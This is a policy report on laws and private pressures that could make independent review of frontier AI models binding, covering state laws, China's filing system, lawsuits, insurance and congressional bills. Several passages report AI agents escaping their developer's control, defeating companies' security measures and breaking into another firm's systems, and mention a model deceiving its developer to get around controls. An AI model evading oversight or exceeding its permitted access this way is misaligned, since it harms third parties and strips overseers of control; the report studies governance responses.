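Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new flagship model before release. If the company is running late and launches a model without those tests, it has broken the law, even though no law required it to make the promise. If it also claims that the biologists tested the model, it has probably committed a separate violation, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

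This gives legal force to pledges that companies could otherwise break with no consequence but criticism. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing the framework might replace "will test every new flagship model" with "may consult outside experts where appropriate", which a company can hardly violate.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no waiting period, so read literally, it would let a company drop the promise, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The attorney general might treat this as evidence of bad faith.

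The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely counts as large, while the maximum fine under the AI Act is at least 3% of turnover. A California case would probably hurt a developer more through publicity or evidence that emerges in court than through the fine.

### California's 2026 laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent review. One of them, SB 813, expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit or hire an approved evaluator as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI model, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore overstates what the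 laws do.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result. They must be independent of those companies in their operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. The agency can set rules for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish its findings on any particular model.

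The incentive to use these organisations comes from a clause about lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI model caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but the person suing could still argue that the audit was poor or that the company ignored it.

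Amendments to SB 813 on 24 August removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety, as well as instructions for the state to develop minimum and more advanced standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed these changes but still thought it was too early for California to have a system for approving evaluators.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from January 2029 nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that examines internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or accept an audit where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair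 its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

The 12-month rule could affect METR, because several of its staff used to work at the companies it examines. Whether METR would have to register depends on the task. Checking whether Anthropic follows the framework that SB 53 requires it to have is probably a covered audit, but testing how well a model can hack probably isn't, because it examines the model rather than a company's controls.

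California does require independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots under SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). Operators of AI chatbots must also assess risks before releasing them, as Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports. These rules protect children from harmful conversations but do not require anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

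### Newsom's executive order

On 18 September, nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom ordered officials to carry out both laws faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites attempts to use AI to create biological weapons and AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. The state must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

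The order also told officials to consult experts and recommend by 16 November 2026 whether to strengthen state law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals they had to consider:

- placing a designated independent verification organisation inside each frontier company to conduct regular audits;
- having such organisations set adequate standards for verifying companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
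- requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models, with continuing independent checks that it works;
- making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Newsom's order imposes none of this on companies. The shutoff revives part of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

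The proposal to verify transparency reports could affect releases the most. A company must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a model. If the legislature required an outsider to verify the report first, the company could not launch the model until the verification was finished. If verification could come after the launch, it would work more like the Illinois audit. An on-site auditor might notice problems sooner, but regular audits need not coincide with a launch.

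The proposal on incidents addresses a gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, causes catastrophic harm, or involves the model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers without hurting anyone may not have to report it.

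### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The prohibition would have relied on the developer's own judgment, without requiring an outside examiner.

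Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the prohibition on release. It closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

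A large developer will have to publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles outside assessments, among other matters. The words "in detail", which are absent from California's text, could help the attorney general challenge a framework that mentions outside evaluators only vaguely. By the time a model launches, the developer must also disclose the extent to which such evaluators were involved. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

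New York requires large frontier developers to register, but it has no procedure for approving a model. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It does not describe the model, so the office cannot tell from it whether a model is safe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

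The office can write rules, however, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly ask developers to disclose who tested a model, for how long and with what access. It probably cannot make a company hire an evaluator, since the legislature chose not to impose that duty.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the law repeats California's disclosure rules, and it includes a registration duty like New York's. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

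The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in such experts. The state does not choose or license the auditor.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether Accenture may audit Anthropic, given their joint business.

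The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related matters, using "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are well established for financial accounts, but nobody has settled them for frontier AI safety. They govern how auditors gather evidence and reach conclusions, but do not determine how much risk from a biological weapon is acceptable. For that, the auditor has to rely largely on the developer's own framework, which is also the weakness of the White House accord.

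The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention testing the model. An auditor might argue that it needs to run tests, for example to check a claim that a safeguard works, but it could also complete the audit using only documents and interviews.

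The auditor's report must describe whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and may still give these officials a redacted version if they ask for the report. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, normally send the AI Office unredacted risk reports.

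A company that does not have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The act sets no penalty for a bad report. But a finding that the company broke its own framework gives the attorney general grounds to investigate and sue, and the public would be able to read at least part of that finding.

Suppose a company's framework promises outside tests before every major launch, but the company skips them for a model it releases in March 2028. An auditor hired in September discovers the omission and delivers the report on 1 December. The company must publish the report by the end of the month, when customers will have been using the model for nine months. The audit reveals the broken promise, which may stay hidden under California's law if the company's own disclosures are misleading.

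### China's assessment and filing

China adopted its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. They apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", a category broad enough to include most chatbots open to the public. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registries of algorithms and models (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, 2026).

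Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, a provider may conduct the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The assessment alone therefore does not guarantee an outside examination, but the filing involves the state. Although the Chinese legal term is "filing", the process works much like approval for a public chatbot, because the provider must complete it before opening the service.

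The 2024 requirements list 31 risks, most of them kinds of unacceptable content. They include attacks on the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A chatbot could refuse every politically sensitive question and still be good at finding flaws in banking software. Passing this assessment is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks that METR and UK AISI look for.

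The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public there. Publishing a model's weights does not appear to trigger the assessment by itself, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China would need an assessment. A model sold only abroad falls outside these rules. The measures therefore offer little protection to foreigners who download Chinese models.

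China's filing requirements help explain the Chinese entries in the AI Safety Index. The index found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek or Alibaba, but both offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so officials should have received filings for those services. A completed filing, however, does not show that anyone independent tested the underlying model for dangerous abilities.

Carvao compares China's system with CAISI's 2026 testing agreements because both let a government see powerful models early. He stresses, however, that China's system is tied to censorship and state supervision, while the American agreements focus on security. The two also differ in that American developers can decline to take part and still release their models.

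### Disclosure, audit and approval side by side

| Law | Disclosure duty | Audit duty | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Public report by deployment, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | None | None |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | None for developers | None for developers; rules for auditors | None |
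| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus company registration | None | None |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (audits from January 2028) | Much as in California, plus company registration and a redacted audit report | Yearly independent audit of compliance, not tied to a launch | None |
| China, Interim Measures (2023) | Filing with the authorities | Security assessment, by the provider or an outside firm | Yes in effect, for public services in mainland China |

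## Making an expectation binding through courts, contracts, insurance and markets

A developer can face consequences for skipping an outside review even where no statute requires one. A court might find the developer careless, or an attorney general might treat a broken promise of review as deception. Customers, insurers and investors can also make review a condition of doing business. Few of these pressures have yet forced a frontier developer to accept a review.

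### Custom and reasonable care

Under negligence law, a person or company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the injuries this causes. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. For a frontier developer, the duty covers building, storing and releasing models. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

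Courts look at what others in an industry do when they decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known American decision on the subject is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. According to the opinion, the tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed weather reports that should have sent them to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

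Judge Learned Hand held two tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. The other companies relied on their crews' private sets, and those on the two tugs were broken. Hand reasoned that a good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The abridged opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* shows that Hand did not have to overrule a custom, because some tugs had radios and some did not. He wrote that those who had thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

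A developer could therefore be negligent even if none of its rivals used outside reviewers. The case against it is stronger when several rivals do, because their practice shows that review is possible and that informed people consider it worthwhile. Their motives for using reviewers matter little, so a habit that falls well short of a social norm can still be evidence of what a careful developer would do.

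A developer that matches its rivals can still lose a lawsuit, however. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case and that departing from one is rarely enough to lose it. In a suit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, the judge let Tesla rely on an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

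Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, because organisations are writing them while there is still little experience of accidents. A second Lawfare essay notes that people have tried for years to define "reasonable" software development and still disagree sharply. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* argues that the lack of a clear standard of care has helped protect software developers from negligence suits. If outside review became common practice, it would supply part of that standard, though developers could still argue about how long a review should last and what it should cover.

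### A suit over a skipped review

Suppose four of five developers have outsiders test every flagship model's hacking ability and safeguards. The fifth relies on its own staff and launches a month earlier. A criminal gang uses the fifth developer's model to break into a town's waterworks and change the chemical dosing. Two hundred residents fall ill and sue the developer.

The developer may owe the residents a duty of care even though they never bought anything from it. The developer will argue that the gang is responsible. The residents will answer that a careful developer guards against foreseeable crimes, and they can probably cite a passage about cyberattacks in the developer's system card as evidence that this crime was foreseeable.

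The residents call an expert to describe the four rivals' reviews as evidence that the developer was careless. The developer replies that its own staff ran equivalent tests and that some of the rivals' reviews lasted only a few days. This reply could persuade a jury if the internal tests were thorough, but it would be less persuasive if the staff had asked for an outside review and management had refused because of the launch date.

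Causation is the hardest thing for the residents to prove. They must show that a review would probably have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the launch. Causation was easier to prove in the tugboat case, because four other tows had taken shelter that day and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The residents could ask evaluators to test the original version of the model. If the evaluators broke its safeguards within hours, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, a jury might well conclude that an earlier test would have had the same result. The developer could point out that reviewers often miss things, or that the gang could have used another model. It could also say that it would have ignored the reviewers because they had no power to stop the launch, but a jury would probably take that as further evidence of carelessness.

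Residents who fell ill could recover damages if they won on all these points. A local brewery that closed for a week because it had no clean water might get nothing. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects people from purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. That rule would exclude many of the losses a cyberattack causes.

Fear of such a suit might encourage developers to arrange reviews, but it might also make them avoid looking for danger. If a reviewer finds a flaw and the developer launches anyway, victims can use the reviewer's report as evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic defect of relying on liability, because society depends on developers to discover and disclose most of the risks. He therefore wants government or credibly neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

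Hurwitz and Lu recount the more encouraging history of medical X-rays. Cautious doctors at first regarded X-rays as a curiosity, but courts soon accepted the images as evidence in malpractice suits, and advisers told surgeons to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. Outside review could spread among developers in the same way if a favourable report helped them in court. But liability would not necessarily lead to searching reviews, because a developer seeking legal protection would want a reviewer who is respectable, discreet and unlikely to find much.

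### Promises as misstatements

A negligence suit needs an injured victim, but under many consumer-protection laws an attorney general can sue a company for misleading the public before anyone is hurt. A developer's false claim that independent experts tested a model could support such a suit. A promise to have future models tested is harder to use, because plans can change. The attorney general would have a better case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

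California has brought a suit of this kind, but about a different promise. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

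The state is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, and also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and cited the independent report on the incident that it had published. Outside scrutiny can therefore help a company defend itself, even if it comes after the harm.

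Florida has come closer to asking a court for compulsory outside review. It sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that the company had replaced months of necessary safety testing of GPT-4o with a one-week evaluation and that Sam Altman had overruled staff who wanted more time (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). OpenAI could reply that outside red-teamers apparently started about two and a half months before GPT-4o's launch. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

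If the judge agreed, the court would impose a duty that no American legislature has imposed on the industry, but the order would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI made a similar point when it said it wanted rules for the entire industry. A group of nonprofits has since sued five developers under California's law on unfair business practices. But they want to stop the development of the most advanced models, which goes far beyond requiring outside review.

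These laws do little to constrain a company that promises nothing. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* describes a suit based on OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as reliable and safe. A developer could advertise its model that way without mentioning outsiders, and a court might find the advertising misleading without considering who tested the model. The wording of more specific promises also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing external reviewers and for their timing and access, but these appear in its chapter on risk reports, so an attorney general could not treat them as a promise that outsiders will test every model before launch. Misstatement law thus gives developers the same reason to promise little as California's SB 53 does.

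### What investors were told

Securities law protects investors in much the same way. A shareholder can sue if a company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors and the shareholder lost money as a result. Suppose a listed developer says outsiders review every flagship model but secretly skips one review. The model then causes a serious incident, the omission comes out and the share price falls by a fifth. Investors who bought shares in reliance on the statement would have a plausible claim. If nothing went wrong, the price might never fall, and investors would then have no loss to recover.

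Lawsuits over companies' claims about AI are increasing. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count by Cornerstone Research of seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The recurring complaints are about exaggerated products, AI spending and attempts to push up share prices. For example, a pension fund sued Apple for promoting a smarter Siri before it had a working version. Safety testing isn't among the main themes, and courts have often been sceptical of these lawsuits.

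The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, has also concentrated on cruder deceptions. It announced three AI cases in August and September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One involved a supposed trading platform that made no trades, and another involved trading bots that did not exist. A false claim that outsiders had reviewed a model would fit the same legal theory but be harder to prove, because the company could usually point to some outside test.

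Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public will give its safety statements more legal weight, because investors may rely on them. When a departing researcher accused the company of recklessness in September, it pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). But its prospectus warns that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will recognise every dangerous capability (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). This warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim that the company misled them about the risk, though it would not excuse a lie about whether a review took place.

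### Government and corporate buyers

A large customer can refuse to buy a model until an outsider has reviewed it. The customer writes this condition into the contract and asks the developer for proof. If the proof is false, the customer can end the contract and perhaps sue for fraud. This requires no new law, and a developer that wants the sale has to comply even if it thinks the review is pointless.

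The June 2026 US executive order does not make participation in its review a condition of federal contracts. But lawyers at Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that developers who decline could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. This is a forecast, and the lawyers name no agency that has turned down a supplier for declining review.

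TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) calls the review "voluntary on paper" but says it may be an unofficial requirement for government suppliers. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June 2026 at the government's request. The delay was a real sacrifice, but it came in the same month that export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI felt a duty to comply. In late July, shortly before officials finished the framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. Testing is therefore voluntary in law for a federal supplier, but refusing it carries a commercial risk that outsiders cannot measure while the framework remains secret.

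Private customers could use the same power. A bank might refuse to install a new model until its supplier provides an evaluator's report on the model's cyber safeguards. TechTarget more modestly suggests that corporate buyers' contracts specify who bears the cost if a government review delays a model, which prepares the customer for a review without demanding one. A customer that demanded the federal review would have trouble checking the result, because nobody has to disclose it.

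A government that uses contracts to secure outside review could later use them to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end a $200 million contract with Anthropic unless the company dropped its limits on military uses of Claude.

### Insurers

An insurer could make outside review a condition of cover. It would ask the developer who had tested each model, charge less if an approved evaluator had done so, and refuse to pay for harm from an untested one. Insurers already have the legal tools to do this. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* tells businesses to expect more and more detailed questions about their use of AI, and warns that an insurer may try to cancel a policy over incomplete or inaccurate answers. A developer that falsely reported an outside review could therefore lose its cover.

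In practice, insurers have mostly been excluding AI or preparing to do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses, written by the industry body ISO, that an insurer can add to a business's general liability policy:

| Clause | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
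| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Another insurer, Berkley, introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. As described, all these exclusions depend on whether AI was involved. A business loses the same cover whether or not anyone reviewed the model it uses, so the exclusions give neither the business nor the developer a reason to pay for testing.

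It isn't yet clear how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might cover AI for an extra premium. Others are already raising premiums or asking more questions, according to the law firm Fenwick. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter, reports that a few specialist insurers are starting to sell the coverage that others exclude. These specialists are the most likely to reward outside review, because they have to tell good risks from bad ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges the rest of the industry to take this approach.

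Insurance discounts may not influence the largest developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds instead. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement, five times the size of OpenAI's cover.

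Suppose an insurer charges a developer $20 million a year, or $12 million if outsiders test every flagship model. The $8 million discount is about Anthropic's hourly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size would not delay a launch by a day to save that amount. A smaller developer might, and so might one whose lenders or customers require it to carry insurance.

Insurance may be unavailable at any price for the catastrophes that reviewers worry about most. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are therefore better placed to demand tests for common and limited harms, such as data breaches, than for a biological attack.

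### Investors, cloud hosts and standards bodies

An investor can insist on outside review before putting in money, and a lender can write it into a loan agreement. Once a company is established, shareholders need votes to impose anything. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, while Google and Amazon will receive shares without votes. Outside investors can sell their shares or decline to buy more, but they cannot outvote the founders. Lenders may have a better chance, because the company's computing commitments, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, far exceed the approximately $131 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

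Investors have a reason to care what other developers do. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A fund that owns shares in several AI companies might press all of them to accept review, since one company skipping it could reduce the value of the others.

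Cloud companies could refuse to run a model that no outsider had tested. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its computing, so it would struggle to survive a joint refusal. But the three are unlikely to threaten one, because a company that turned Anthropic away would put income at risk. The agreements thezvi lists commit Anthropic to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. All three also sell competing models, so if one of them blocked a rival's launch on safety grounds, the rival would suspect a commercial motive. The threat also would not work against Google or any other developer that runs its models in its own data centres.

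Standards bodies can publish a method for outside review, certify companies that follow it and exclude members that do not, but they have no customers or money to withhold. Hurwitz and Lu describe how voluntary standards become mandatory in practice once contracts, insurance policies or regulations refer to them. This process took decades for car safety, and AI is at a much earlier stage. There are several competing AI frameworks, and courts and regulators have adopted few of them. One of the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification under it is useful to customers but does not replace an outside test of a particular model.

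### Indifferent developers and free weights

Public criticism has little effect on a developer that doesn't care about its reputation. The table shows how much the other pressures affect such a developer, and how much they affect one that openly releases its model's weights.

| Mechanism | Developer indifferent to its reputation | Publisher of free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if it has assets a court can seize | Yes in principle, but causation is harder to prove |
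| Misstatement law | Only if it has made claims about review | Only if it has made claims about review |
| Buyers' conditions | Yes, if it wants the contract | Weakly, because there may be no sale to lose |
| Insurance | Only if it needs cover | Rarely |
| Investors and lenders | Yes, while it needs their money | Yes, while it needs their money |
| Cloud hosts | Yes, if it rents its computers | Before publication, but hardly afterwards |
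| Standards bodies | Only through buyers, insurers, regulators or courts | Only through buyers, insurers, regulators or courts |

Negligence has the widest reach because it requires no promise, customer or sale. Ramakrishnan notes that it can cover free releases, stolen weights and harm from internal use. Some forms of product liability do not require proof of carelessness, but product liability often cannot cover these cases because it generally applies to things a company sells or distributes commercially. American courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product.

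Someone injured through a free model would still have a difficult case. The attacker may have retrained the model, and the publisher would blame the changes. But a court could reasonably expect more care, including an outside review, before a release that nobody can undo. Even a successful plaintiff may collect nothing if the publisher is abroad and has no assets in the country where the harm occurs.

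Buyers have less influence over free weights than over a paid service. A bank can decide not to use an untested open model, but the publisher loses no payment and criminals can still download the model. A federal agency could not ask for the White House review, because the framework leaves out open-weight models. Buyers can still influence publishers that earn money from other products. Alibaba gives away models and also sells cloud computing, so a large cloud customer could make outside tests of the free models a condition of buying its cloud services.

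Private pressure could do almost nothing to make a developer accept a review before release if the company had its own computers, ample money and no need for government contracts, had made no public promises, and published its weights from a country whose courts ignored foreign judgments. Such pressure works best on developers that sell to cautious customers and have made detailed public commitments, and many of those already let outsiders test their models.

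## The case for and against compulsory review before release

A law could bind developers that private pressure cannot influence, at least those that do business where the law applies. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would require outside review of frontier models. None had become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bills differ mainly in who examines a model and who can stop its release.

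### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act resembles a compulsory version of Executive Order 14409. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30.

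Under a bill before two House committees, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from waiting indefinitely for an answer, but if the NSA were overworked, models would be deployed unexamined.

Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board and allowed 45 days for a review. Opponents blocked it in September 2026.

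Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act is the clearest example of an approval system in the group. Hashim and colleagues write that it would have independent verification organisations test advanced models and would bar developers from releasing a model without approval.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that only the very largest developers would have to hire verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would continuously assess a company's governance, monitoring and safeguards.

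The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as a present or impending one. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it, according to PolicyRisk.

The July version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

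They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal.) Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

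The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the regular tests would begin around September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

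Compulsory testing has been before Congress since 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a programme in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of such bills, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump favours voluntary commitments.

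California might act first. On 18 November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, though this too is only a recommendation.

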